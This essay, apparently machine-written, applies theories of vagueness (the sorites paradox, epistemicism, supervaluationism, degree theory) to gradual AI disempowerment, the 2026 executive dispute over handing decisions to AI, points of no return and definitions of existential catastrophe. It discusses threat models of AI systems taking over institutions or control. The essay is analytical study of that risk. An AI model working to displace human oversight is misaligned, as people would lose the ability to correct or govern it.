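# Theories of vagueness and the onset of gradual AI disempowerment

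## Handing over decisions one at a time, and the argument of the heap

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps in the development and adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), without a sudden takeover. People would hand decisions to AI systems one kind at a time, often for good reasons. Some researchers think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future, whether or not people die out. If it did, there might be no single handover that anyone could identify as the cause. Philosophers have worked on similar puzzles since the fourth century BC. Words like "heap" and "bald" are vague, meaning that they have no clear boundary, and rival theories of vagueness give different accounts of when a disaster starts in a long series of small steps.

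### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI executives argued in public over whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human intelligence. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will hand authority to such systems and in many cases should. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the machine is the safer driver, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. Critics replied that this would put people on a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

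Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he complained that the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more agency for AI in such work is "clearly desirable in many cases". Axios stood by its story. In December, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing.

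Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing is clear at the extremes. An AI system that drives a car does not govern anybody, while one that makes the laws, commands the police and cannot be voted out does. Some of Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills collected, describe cases in between. He has spoken of research laboratories in which AI systems lead and give orders to humans. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Deciding what everyone gets paid for is a task, in a way, but it is also a fair part of what governments do. Amodei accepts that these intermediate cases need care, since he would slow or stop some deployments where they threaten severe job losses, or where AI helps to build the next generation of AI without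 adequate human supervision. But Mills and Castro quote nothing from him or his rivals that specifies where doing tasks becomes governing.

Some decisions have already been handed over. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Axios's framing of the issue because some decision-making power will obviously sit with AI systems, and his own coding assistant was exercising a little of it as he wrote. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (The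 Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) warned that the world is "approaching a point" where key decisions could pass from humans to machines, which assumes that there is such a point.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The fullest statement of the worry, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), predates the dispute. It describes a danger different from the abrupt takeover that most writing on AI safety had considered. It starts with the question of why the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people control them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need people. A firm cannot run without workers, and a state cannot run without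 taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have to keep many humans reasonably content even when no law obliges them to.

Institutions need people less once AI can do the work and the thinking. A state that gets its revenue from automated industry and its security from automated forces has less reason to care what its citizens want, and the citizens have less to bargain with when it stops caring. Their explicit control therefore weakens along with the implicit control they had from being needed. The losses also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. The argument requires only that firms, governments and individuals keep adopting whatever works better or costs less, not that any AI system rebel or deceive anyone. Nobody has yet measured how much effect these incentives have, but the argument explains how people could lose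 control through a series of decisions that each looked sensible to the people making them.

Kulveit and colleagues count people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They distinguish two levels of severity. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than now, while their share of the economy and their influence over its direction shrink towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure what they need to live. The distinction also applies to culture and the state. For example, a state could look after its citizens generously while ignoring their opinions, or it could stop looking after them.

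That definition depends heavily on the word "meaningfully". If a town's residents still choose the colour of the buses while AI systems set the routes, fares and budget, the residents have some influence over their transport. More information about the buses may not settle whether that influence is meaningful. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They ask about key thresholds or tipping points in the process of disempowerment, but not what it would mean for "disempowered" to have a threshold at all.

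### A series of a thousand steps

As a simple model, suppose that people hand 1,000 kinds of important decision to AI systems, one kind at a time. At step 0 people decide everything. At step 1 they hand over one kind of decision, perhaps the pricing of train tickets, and at step 2 another. As the series goes on, courts, parliaments and company boards find it harder to reverse what the systems decide, and at step 1,000 no human institution can in practice overturn any decision.

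| Steps | Are people disempowered? |
|---|---|
| 0 to 400 | Clearly not |
| 401 to 700 | Borderline |
| 701 to 1,000 | Clearly yes |

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey or measurement. The reasoning would be the same with 50 steps or a million, or with the borderline stretch in a different place. The example also gives that stretch sharper edges than it would really have. Twilight is a borderline case between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins either. Philosophers call this further unclarity higher-order vagueness.

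A real handover would be messier. It could reverse for a while, and different countries would hand over decisions in different orders. A more serious problem is that decisions differ in importance. If one step handed over command of a nuclear arsenal, people could reasonably single it out as the step that mattered, and the puzzle would lose much of its force. The model deals with this by dividing important decisions into smaller ones, so that maintenance schedules, alert levels, target lists and the authority to launch are each handed over separately. That seems realistic for most of what governments and firms do, because automation tends to arrive piecemeal. But some important decisions, perhaps including the authority to launch, may not divide so neatly.

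### What makes a word vague

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the ordinary facts. The borderline cases in a series make up its borderline region, which philosophers also call the penumbra.

The condition about knowing the facts rules out cases that are unclear only because someone lacks information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whose mother cannot tell by looking whether he is obese. She divides his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and counts him as obese if the result is above 30. This calculation may settle the question. The boy is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible method of inquiry could settle it.

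More information could clear up much of the present uncertainty about AI. Nobody has a full list of the important decisions that AI systems now make, and the tracking that Kulveit and colleagues propose would help to provide one. A complete list would record who or what made every important decision and whether any human could have reversed it. If that list put the world at step 550 in the series of handovers, two people could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether humanity had lost meaningful influence, even with no facts left to look up.

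It is plausible that such steps exist, but this is an assumption. People sometimes declare a question unanswerable too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can answer "Where does a snake's tail begin?" by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds like a riddle about vagueness. Closer study of what influence consists in might similarly shrink the borderline region of "disempowered", though it is hard to see how it could eliminate that region while the definition contains a word like "meaningfully".

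Vagueness is easy to confuse with ambiguity, which is having more than one meaning, and with generality, which is applying broadly. The word "child" is all three. It is ambiguous because it can mean anyone's offspring or only an immature human being. It is general because it covers boys and girls. It is vague because, even when it means an immature human being, some adolescents are neither clearly children nor clearly not. "Disempowered" is also all three. It can mean relative or absolute disempowerment, it covers losses in the economy, culture and politics, and it still has borderline cases when a speaker specifies relative disempowerment in the economy alone.

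A speaker can remove an ambiguity by saying which meaning they had in mind, but this does not remove vagueness. Someone who says that by "child" they mean any person under eighteen is drawing a line for a purpose, as legislators do, rather than reporting what the word already meant. Amodei's reply to Axios was a complaint about ambiguity. "Handing decisions to AI" could mean letting it govern or letting it finish a job, and he said which he meant. The complaint may well be fair, but "govern" is still vague.

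### The argument of the heap

The oldest puzzle about vagueness is the sorites argument, named after the Greek *soros*, a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and by the same reasoning, neither do a million.

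The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for an argument of this kind. The cases must form a finite series ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The thousand-step series meets the third condition by construction, and it meets the second if people can divide the important decisions into small enough steps. Treating it as meeting the first is a simplification, because the number of kinds of decision handed to AI is at best a rough guide to how much influence people have left.

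Run forwards, the argument goes like this:

1. At step 0, people are not disempowered.
2. At every step, if people are not disempowered, then one more handover will not disempower them.
3. Therefore, at step 1,000, people are not disempowered.

The conclusion is that a world in which no human institution can overturn any decision is harmless as far as disempowerment goes. Each premise looks acceptable. The second only generalises what a manager might say when approving the next piece of automation, that this one change will not make humanity lose its influence.

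The same reasoning also works in reverse, starting from step 1,000, where people are disempowered. If people are disempowered at some step, taking back one kind of decision would not restore their influence, so they were also disempowered one step earlier. Repeating this a thousand times leads to the conclusion that people are disempowered even at step 0, where they decide everything. The argument therefore implies that people have already lost their influence, wherever in the series the world is today. Someone who thinks one more handover cannot matter because machines already run everything is following part of this reasoning.

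The comforting argument, which runs forward, and the bleak one, which runs backward, share their main premise. Suppose D(n) means "people are disempowered at step n". The comforting argument relies on "if not D(n), then not D(n+1)", and the bleak one relies on "if D(n+1), then D(n)". These are contrapositives, so they are equivalent in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and textbooks. A person therefore cannot use the premise to approve the next handover and then reject it when a fatalist uses it to argue backward. Combined with the plain facts that people are not disempowered at step 0 and are disempowered at step 1,000, the premise produces a contradiction.

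The critics of handover spoke of a slippery slope, which is a different argument from the sorites. A person who warns of a slippery slope predicts that once people have handed over one decision, they will find the next harder to refuse. Evidence about firms, voters and machines can support that prediction or count against it. The sorites argument concerns whether "disempowered" is the right word for each step, not how likely people are to reach it, so it would still apply if people were free to stop at any step they chose.

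### Why the paradox is hard

Since the conclusions are absurd, something must have gone wrong. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, held that vagueness is a defect of ordinary language and that logic does not apply to vague words. If so, we would have to reject the sorites argument, but also every good argument that uses the word "disempowered". One could also accept the paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. Nobody could then ever be disempowered, as the forward argument concludes. Most philosophers prefer to look for a fault in the argument itself.

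The obvious premise to doubt is the main one, that one more handover never makes the difference. There is also an independent reason to reject it. The logician George Boolos observed that a premise of this form implies more than the modest statements about neighbouring steps that make it attractive. It also directly implies that if people are not disempowered at step 0, they are not disempowered at step 1,000, which nobody would accept on its own. Perhaps people miss this because they hear the premise as a loose generalisation, like "people have ten toes", which allows for the odd exception. The argument needs a strict version that holds at every one of the thousand steps.

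But if the premise is false, there is an exception, and this is where the trouble starts. In classical logic, to deny that every step is harmless in this sense is to assert that some step is not:

for some n, people are not disempowered at step n, and they are disempowered at step n+1.

The same result follows without using the premise. People are disempowered at step 1,000, and any non-empty set of whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 has a smallest member, so there is a first step at which people are disempowered. This first step is not step 0, so people are not disempowered at the step immediately before it, and the word has a cut-off. The argument uses only the two ends of the series and elementary arithmetic, and does not depend on facts about AI or any opinion about language.

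Because the steps outside the borderline region are clear, the cut-off would have to fall within that region or at its edge. Suppose it is step 523, where people hand over the allocation of hospital beds to software. Then humanity had meaningful influence over its affairs while administrators assigned the beds and lost it when software took over, although hardly anything else in the world had changed. Almost nobody finds this believable, and choosing a different step makes it no more so. People who understand the word therefore seem required both to draw a line somewhere in the series and not to draw one.

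Merely adding a middle category, "neither disempowered nor not", does not help. It replaces the line between disempowered and not disempowered with two new lines, at steps 401 and 701 in the example, and the same question applies to each.

Of the many answers philosophers have offered, three families of theory are the most useful for thinking about handover. Epistemicists hold that every vague word has an exact cut-off, so one particular handover disempowers humanity, but nobody can know which. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact, so for a range of steps, whether people are disempowered has no settled answer. Degree theorists give sentences about borderline cases a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), so "people are disempowered" becomes gradually truer as the handovers go on.

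Kulveit and colleagues use none of these theories, and the philosophers who developed them wrote mostly about heaps, hair, height and age. What each theory implies for the loss of human influence is therefore largely an inference from two separate literatures, and the theory's defenders might not accept every step. The implications also depend on which loss is meant, since people may lose influence at a different time from when they lose the chance of regaining it, or when the future loses most of its value.

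## What exactly would begin: lost influence, irreversibility or lost value

Gradual disempowerment could be said to become a catastrophe when people stop having meaningful influence, when they pass the point of no return after which they cannot regain it, or when the future loses most of its value. These dates could be decades apart. People might lose their influence for ten years and then recover it. They might pass the point of no return while parliaments and company boards still seem to be in charge. They might even lose their influence permanently without the future losing most of its value, because the AI systems running the world happen to treat everyone generously.

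### Lacking influence

Lacking influence is a state, like being in debt, that people can enter and leave more than once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents influence on a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence over events. The paper does not calibrate the scale or set a universal threshold on it, and it leaves open how to count influence that only a few people hold. If a hundred officials could overrule every AI system and nobody else could overrule any, humanity as a whole would have influence, though almost no individual would.

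Sienicki and Sienicki use "agency" to mean people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People can have agency without supervising everything an AI system does. A government that lets software assess everyone's taxes keeps its agency if the legislature can replace the software next year. If no official remembers how to assess taxes without the software, the legislature still has the legal right to replace it but has lost most of its practical ability to do so.

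Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, together with the permanent loss of any realistic means of restoring that influence. A low position on the scale is therefore not yet an existential catastrophe, and neither temporary delegation nor a finite interruption of control qualifies as permanent disempowerment. So they distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will keep or regain it. A country under foreign occupation may have little influence over its own affairs but a good chance of recovering it when the war ends. If a prosperous democracy is installing systems it will never be able to remove, it may have plenty of influence today and poor prospects of keeping it.

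### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that people planning careers in AI safety should pay less attention to when AI systems take political control than to when it becomes too late to change course. He gave three examples of how it could become too late before AI takes control. In the first, a laboratory has a superhuman system that it keeps confined, nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and competitors are about to release their own. In the second, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments will not take the risk seriously, although AI is still weak at most other things. In the third, which is the closest to gradual disempowerment, limited AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that there is too much political opposition to slowing progress or keeping AI out of positions of power.

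Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost over several years rather than in one day, and that the loss might already have begun. One reader replied that Kokotajlo had treated this as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality, and that any "date" could only approximate a continuous loss. The reader compared the problem to a falling ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what people have to stop it with. If their net breaks above a certain momentum, they have until the ball reaches that momentum, and a stronger net would give them longer. Similarly, researchers who can only publish warnings may reach their point of no return years before a government that can close data centres.

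Kokotajlo largely agreed, but noted that he had tied the date to a "we", meaning a group with some influence to lose. He also said he meant a loss relative to the influence the group has now. Otherwise a pessimist might have to say that the point of no return came long ago, when the group had far more influence than it does now.

If a group loses influence at a steady rate and always uses "now" as the baseline, its point of no return stays equally far in the future, however little influence it has left. Suppose its influence shrinks by 5% a year and the point of no return comes when half of its present influence has gone. In 2027 the group would expect to reach that point in about 2041, but in 2041 it would expect to reach it in about 2055. Fixing the baseline at one year, such as 2027, solves this problem but requires somebody to choose the year.

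More recently, Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to explain why a loss of influence would become hard to undo. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) The paper describes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which normal institutional processes cannot rebuild people's capacity to govern. In Sahoo's model, institutions forget how to do what they no longer do. An institution that delegates all its decisions to AI loses 8% of its remaining capacity each year, and another 9% if it leaves that capacity unused. Once capacity falls far enough, rebuilding it would take so much sustained investment, in competition with AI systems that already do the work, that it would not be rational for institutions to attempt it.

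The model reaches this threshold after 15 to 20 years on its central assumptions, after 8 to 12 if capacity erodes faster and after 40 to 50 if it erodes more slowly. These figures are rough because nobody has observed a government run by AI, so Sahoo took the rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and fading skills. The equation for capacity has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can never rise. The model therefore assumes part of the irreversibility it is supposed to explain.

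Sahoo accepts that the threshold varies with how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions delegate and which parts of them lose capacity. It must also depend on what counts as a normal institutional process. An ordinary annual budget might never pay for retraining thousands of officials, but an emergency programme on the scale of a wartime mobilisation might.

### From lost influence to lost value

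Even a permanent loss of influence need not be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki say it would be one only if it curtailed humanity's future potential, and that judging this involves deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Hilary Greaves goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). On her account, even a takeover by AI systems without feelings, followed by human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if those systems went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Many people would disagree. Someone who thinks self-government is valuable in itself will count the loss of influence as a loss of value, while for someone who cares only about how well lives go, the answer depends on what the AI systems do next.

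In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be worlds where there are no humans, where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or where civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Permanent disempowerment could lead to the last kind.

Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord on how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. He includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, and writes, "I leave the thresholds vague". He adds only that the greater part of our potential must be gone and very little must remain. The second condition is stricter, since a loss of 60% would meet the first, but most people would not call the remaining 40% very little.

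Ord also dates a slow catastrophe to its point of no return. If people's actions today lock in a climate disaster that arrives centuries later, he dates the existential catastrophe to those actions, because that is when humanity's potential is destroyed. He applies the same rule when estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The rule gives a catastrophe a date only if its point of no return has one.

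Greaves surveys several ways of replacing "potential" with something more exact. The one that best fits a gradual process compares the prospects for humanity at two times. On this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between a time t₁ and a later time t₂ if and only if

E[V, p₁] − E[V, p₂] > α × (E[V, p₁] − E[V, pₓ]).

V is the value of how things turn out, and p₁ and p₂ are the objective chances of different futures at t₁ and t₂. E[V, p₁] is the expected value at t₁, found by multiplying the value of each possible future by its chance and adding the results. pₓ gives the chances at t₁ supposing that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value that would be lost through immediate extinction, and α is a large fraction below 1. An existential catastrophe thus occurs over a period if humanity's prospects worsen by more than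 a large fraction of the loss that extinction at the start would have caused.

Greaves means the chances that figure in ordinary descriptions of people and politics, such as John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even, rather than the chances of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a physical chance of 1, and nothing that happens could change its expected value. It is unclear which level of description should supply the chances, so she leans towards a different definition, which also contains α but is based on the evaluator's evidence.

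Greaves leaves the value of α open. In a footnote she calls it "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and says this is desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way. She suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

### A catastrophe without a first day

To see what this definition implies for a gradual loss, suppose that extinction has a value of zero and that the expected value of the future falls by 5% a year.

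A steady fall in expected value cannot be certain beforehand, because the expected value in 2027 would already include any loss that was certain in 2027. Expected value falls when something that might have gone well does not. Suppose the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or no better than extinction, with a value of 0, and the chance of a good future is 80%. Governments have a one-in-six chance this year of agreeing a treaty that would make a good future certain. If they fail, the chance of a good future drops to 76%, so expected value falls by 5%. (The average of the two outcomes, one-sixth of 100% plus five-sixths of 76%, is still 80%.) If similar negotiations fail every year, at suitable odds, expected value keeps falling by 5% a year.

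With extinction at zero, the future after n years has 0.95ⁿ of its initial expected value. Under the definition, an existential catastrophe has occurred over those years if 1 − 0.95ⁿ is greater than α.

| Length of period | Expected value left at the end | Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Catastrophe if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95.0% | No | No |
| 13 years | 51.3% | No | No |
| 14 years | 48.8% | Yes | No |
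| 44 years | 10.5% | Yes | No |
| 45 years | 9.9% | Yes | Yes |

No single year is an existential catastrophe, whether α is 50% or 90%. If α is 50%, one occurs in every 14-year period but in no shorter period. If α is 90%, the period must be at least 45 years long.

A sudden disaster can be dated more precisely. If the expected value fell by 60% in one afternoon, every period containing that afternoon would count as catastrophic at α = 50%, and one could shorten the period until only the afternoon was left. With the steady fall, no period shorter than 14 years qualifies. The catastrophe also has no day on which it began, since the years 2027 to 2041 and the years 2041 to 2055 both qualify and share only the moment where they meet.

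Even if everyone agreed that α was exactly 50%, the steady fall would still have no first day, because the definition applies to periods and no short period qualifies. Vagueness is therefore not the main reason the first day is missing. It does affect how long the period must be, which could reasonably be anything from 14 to 45 years. It also affects the first date by which a catastrophe has occurred, counting from a fixed start. If the start is 2027, that date is 2041 if α is 50% and 2072 if α is 90%. With the start fixed, the years form a series like the thousand handovers, and one can ask in which year "people have lost a large fraction of the expected value" first becomes true.

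Real losses would probably be uneven. If one year brought a fall of 30% and every other year brought one of 5%, any eight-year period that included the bad year would meet the definition at α = 50%. People would naturally say that the bad year caused most of the damage, but that year would not meet the definition on its own. It would be clear when the catastrophe was at its worst, but not when it began.

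### Hidden facts and tipping points

People can fail to identify the start of a catastrophe for reasons other than vagueness. In an example Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance movement forms, hoping to overthrow it. Powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. The rest of humanity could spend its remaining history reasonably hoping for a recovery that will not happen.

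It seems natural to say that the existential catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and that anyone who later discovers the lock-in is only learning about it. But if an event counts as an existential catastrophe when learning of it should greatly lower one's expectations, the discovery itself looks like one, because people learn that recovery is impossible. Greaves would prefer to avoid this result. A definition based on objective chances avoids it, since the chance of recovery was already close to zero before anyone found out.

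The people in this story don't know a fact that somebody else knows, and they could learn it from a defector or captured documents. At step 550 of the thousand handovers, there may be no such fact to discover. Epistemicists think there is still a fact that people at that step don't know, but one they couldn't learn from any defector or document.

A tipping point, by contrast, is a level at which a small change in the cause produces a large change in what follows. *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* (2020) gives an example from a simplified climate model, in which the tipping point is a carbon dioxide concentration of 478.6 parts per million. In its simulations, which start in 2019, no run reaches that level if countries begin cutting emissions at once and continue for 50 years, and they can still avoid it if they begin five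 years later. The real climate may tip at a different concentration, and scientists may be unsure which, but this uncertainty is about how the climate behaves, so better measurements and models could reduce it. They would not reveal the cut-off in a sorites argument, because nothing else need change suddenly at that step.

Gradual disempowerment might still have a tipping point. Sahoo says the model has two stable outcomes. Institutions that start with enough capacity can keep delegation within limits, while those that start with too little slide into delegating everything. If that were true of real institutions, causes would set the boundary between the two outcomes, and people would have good reason to stay on the safe side of it however "disempowered" is defined. Nobody has yet shown that real governments behave like this. Sahoo's historical evidence comes only from the United States,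 where spending classified as preventive fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover after the financial crisis. That is consistent with a loss that is hard to reverse, but it does not locate a threshold.

Tipping points can also be less sharp than the term suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate a rapid deterioration with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. As its input goes from −2 to 2, the output rises from about 0.12 to 0.88 without a jump. If the loss of control followed such a curve, people could identify the dangerous stretch, but the question "When did control tip over?" would also have borderline answers.

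### Whether "irreversible" is itself vague

Irreversibility does not provide a sharp line for when disempowerment begins, because the useful senses of "irreversible" are themselves vague. People may disagree about whether their influence is still meaningful, while whether they can recover it may seem to have a yes-or-no answer. But it has one only if "irreversible" is defined in a way that is too exact to be useful.

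Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one strict sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost those hours forever. By this standard each of the thousand handovers is irreversible, including the first, because nobody can change the fact that it happened.

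In another exact sense, which requires that recovery be literally impossible, no loss is irreversible. Greaves considers this kind of possibility when she asks whether "potential" could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. She rejects this reading because almost nothing is literally impossible. A freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity after extinction, so on this reading people would keep their potential even if they died out.

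People usually mean something between these extremes, which depends on how likely recovery is. Greaves also describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown before humanity dies out. She thinks it would still be an existential catastrophe despite this small chance of escape. Most people would probably agree, and would call the situation irreversible for practical purposes. But raising the chance to 1.1% hardly seems to change that, and neither does adding another tenth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts every such step will end up calling a dictatorship irreversible when it has a 99% chance of falling. "Irreversible" is therefore subject to its own sorites argument, and in a gradual handover the chance of recovery could pass continuously through all the intermediate values.

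Possible recoveries also differ in how long they would take and how much harm they would do. People might regain control in five years or only in five hundred, and they might do it through an ordinary vote or only by shutting down the power grid and accepting a famine. A definition could fix the chance of recovery at 1% and still be vague about the time and the harm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on how far the effects of an action would persist if people later regretted it and changed their behaviour.

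Sunstein offers two clearer meanings for "irreversible". The first, from economics, is that when people do not know how bad a loss will be, it is worth paying something to keep their options open, much as an investor might buy land with gold under it in case mining becomes profitable. On this view, a loss matters more the more flexibility it removes, so nobody has to decide exactly where reversible ends and irreversible begins. The second comes from environmental ethics, where an irreversible loss can mean the loss of something distinctive that nothing else makes up for, such as a species. Sunstein wrote about the environment, but both ideas apply to handover. Paying to keep trained officials who could take over from an AI system keeps an option open, while people who believe that no amount of prosperity could compensate for the loss of self-government are saying that the loss would be irreversible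 in the second sense.

One could also define permanence by what actually happens, without considering chances. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by some arbitrary date shows that a loss is irreversible. If permanent disempowerment meant disempowerment that never ends, it would begin when people had meaningful influence for the last time. That would remove the vagueness of "permanent", though not of "meaningful influence". But Sienicki and Sienicki also require that people have no realistic means of restoring their influence, and whether a means is realistic depends on its chance of success.

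Judging permanence by chances and judging it by actual history give different answers if an unlikely recovery occurs. Suppose the dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling does fall after fifty years. By actual history, people were never permanently disempowered. Greaves suggests describing the same history as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Her description fits what people had reason to fear when the dictatorship began, since they could not have waited fifty years to find out whether the takeover was worth preventing.

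## Epistemicism: a last safe step that nobody can know

Epistemicists accept that one particular handover disempowers humanity, a conclusion almost nobody else can believe. On their view, "disempowered" has a cut-off as exact as that of "over eighteen", and the word is vague only because people cannot find out where the cut-off is. Here, a step in the thousand-step series counts as safe if people are not disempowered at it, whatever else may be wrong with the world. Epistemicism therefore implies that there is a last safe step, and that the next handover disempowers people even if it only lets software allocate hospital beds.

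The best-known defence of the view is Timothy Williamson's book *Vagueness* (1994). Its central thesis, as summarised in his *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997), is that even in a borderline case, someone who uses a vague word says something true or false, but nobody can find out which. Roy Sorensen had defended a similar view in the 1980s and returned to it in *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001), mainly to explain why so many philosophers, himself included, find it incredible.

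### The case for an exact cut-off

Beall's review of Sorensen's *Vagueness and Contradiction* quotes his basic argument. The argument is about a heap of sand, but it uses the same reasoning that gave the thousand-step series a first step at which people are disempowered. It needs only textbook logic and agreement about the two ends of the series. Sorensen adds "Ouch!" when he reaches the sharp threshold, but epistemicists do not try to avoid this conclusion.

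Williamson also argues that a sentence about a borderline case is either true or false. He relies on two principles about truth that seem too obvious to dispute. The sentence "people are disempowered at step 550" is true if and only if people are disempowered at step 550, and it is false if and only if they are not. Suppose the sentence is neither. Since it is not true, people are not disempowered at step 550. Since it is not false, it is not the case that they are not disempowered. These two conclusions contradict each other, so the sentence must be true or false.

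Wright (1994) replies in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that this refutes only the view that "borderline" is a third condition that excludes the other two. Wright thinks a borderline case is a matter left open. Two competent people can disagree about whether a thinning man is bald without either making a mistake, which could not happen if his condition ruled out both answers. Someone who says only that people are neither definitely disempowered nor definitely not disempowered at step 550 has not denied that the sentence is true, nor that it is false, so no contradiction follows. Supervaluationists also avoid the contradiction because, as Teller (2024) explains in *Williamson’s Epistemicism and Properties Accounts of Predicates*, they give "true" a meaning on which the two principles fail. The argument is therefore most convincing to people who already accept the classical account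 of truth.

Another of Sorensen's arguments, about identical clones growing tall at the same rate, also applies to handover. If two countries hand over the same decisions in the same order and at the same speed, but one starts a day earlier, it seems obvious that that country will become disempowered first. If so, there is a time at which one country is disempowered and the other is not, although only a day's handovers separate them. The same reasoning applies if the head start is an hour or a minute, so the cut-off must be exact.

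Wright answers that starting first guarantees finishing first only if the finish is as precise as the start. "Has begun to hand over decisions" becomes true at a definite moment. If "disempowered" does not, a one-day head start may be too short for there to be a time when one country is disempowered and the other is not. Wright concedes that this answer needs an account of "definitely" that does not reintroduce hidden cut-offs, and he only sketches one.

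Much of epistemicism's appeal is that it keeps classical logic. Nearly every word is vague, so a philosopher who gives up classical logic for vague words gives it up for most of what people say. Williamson calls classical logic and the account of meaning that goes with it "vastly superior" to their rivals in simplicity, power and past success. Beall agrees that anyone who treats classical logic as non-negotiable should be an epistemicist, but thinks most philosophers find epistemicism incredible because they don't treat classical logic that way. Edgington (2010), in *Sorensen on vagueness and contradiction*, agrees with Sorensen that the main premise of the sorites argument is false, but denies that sharp boundaries follow.

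Sorensen attributes the incredulity to psychology. He argues that people round off insignificant differences, and that competent English speakers feel compelled to accept every statement of the form "if step 522 is safe, so is step 523", including whichever one is false. If he is right, the fact that any particular cut-off seems absurd is poor evidence that there isn't one. It isn't evidence that there is one either, since people would round off small differences whether or not a cut-off existed.

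### How usage could pick out one step

Nobody ever decided at which step "disempowered" starts to apply. On Williamson's view, people's use of the word settles it anyway. Wright thinks the deepest problem with this view is explaining how use could do this. He asks how people's habits with "tall" could put its threshold at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches. Epistemicists have said almost nothing about this, and Wright calls their position an invitation to "semantic mysticism".

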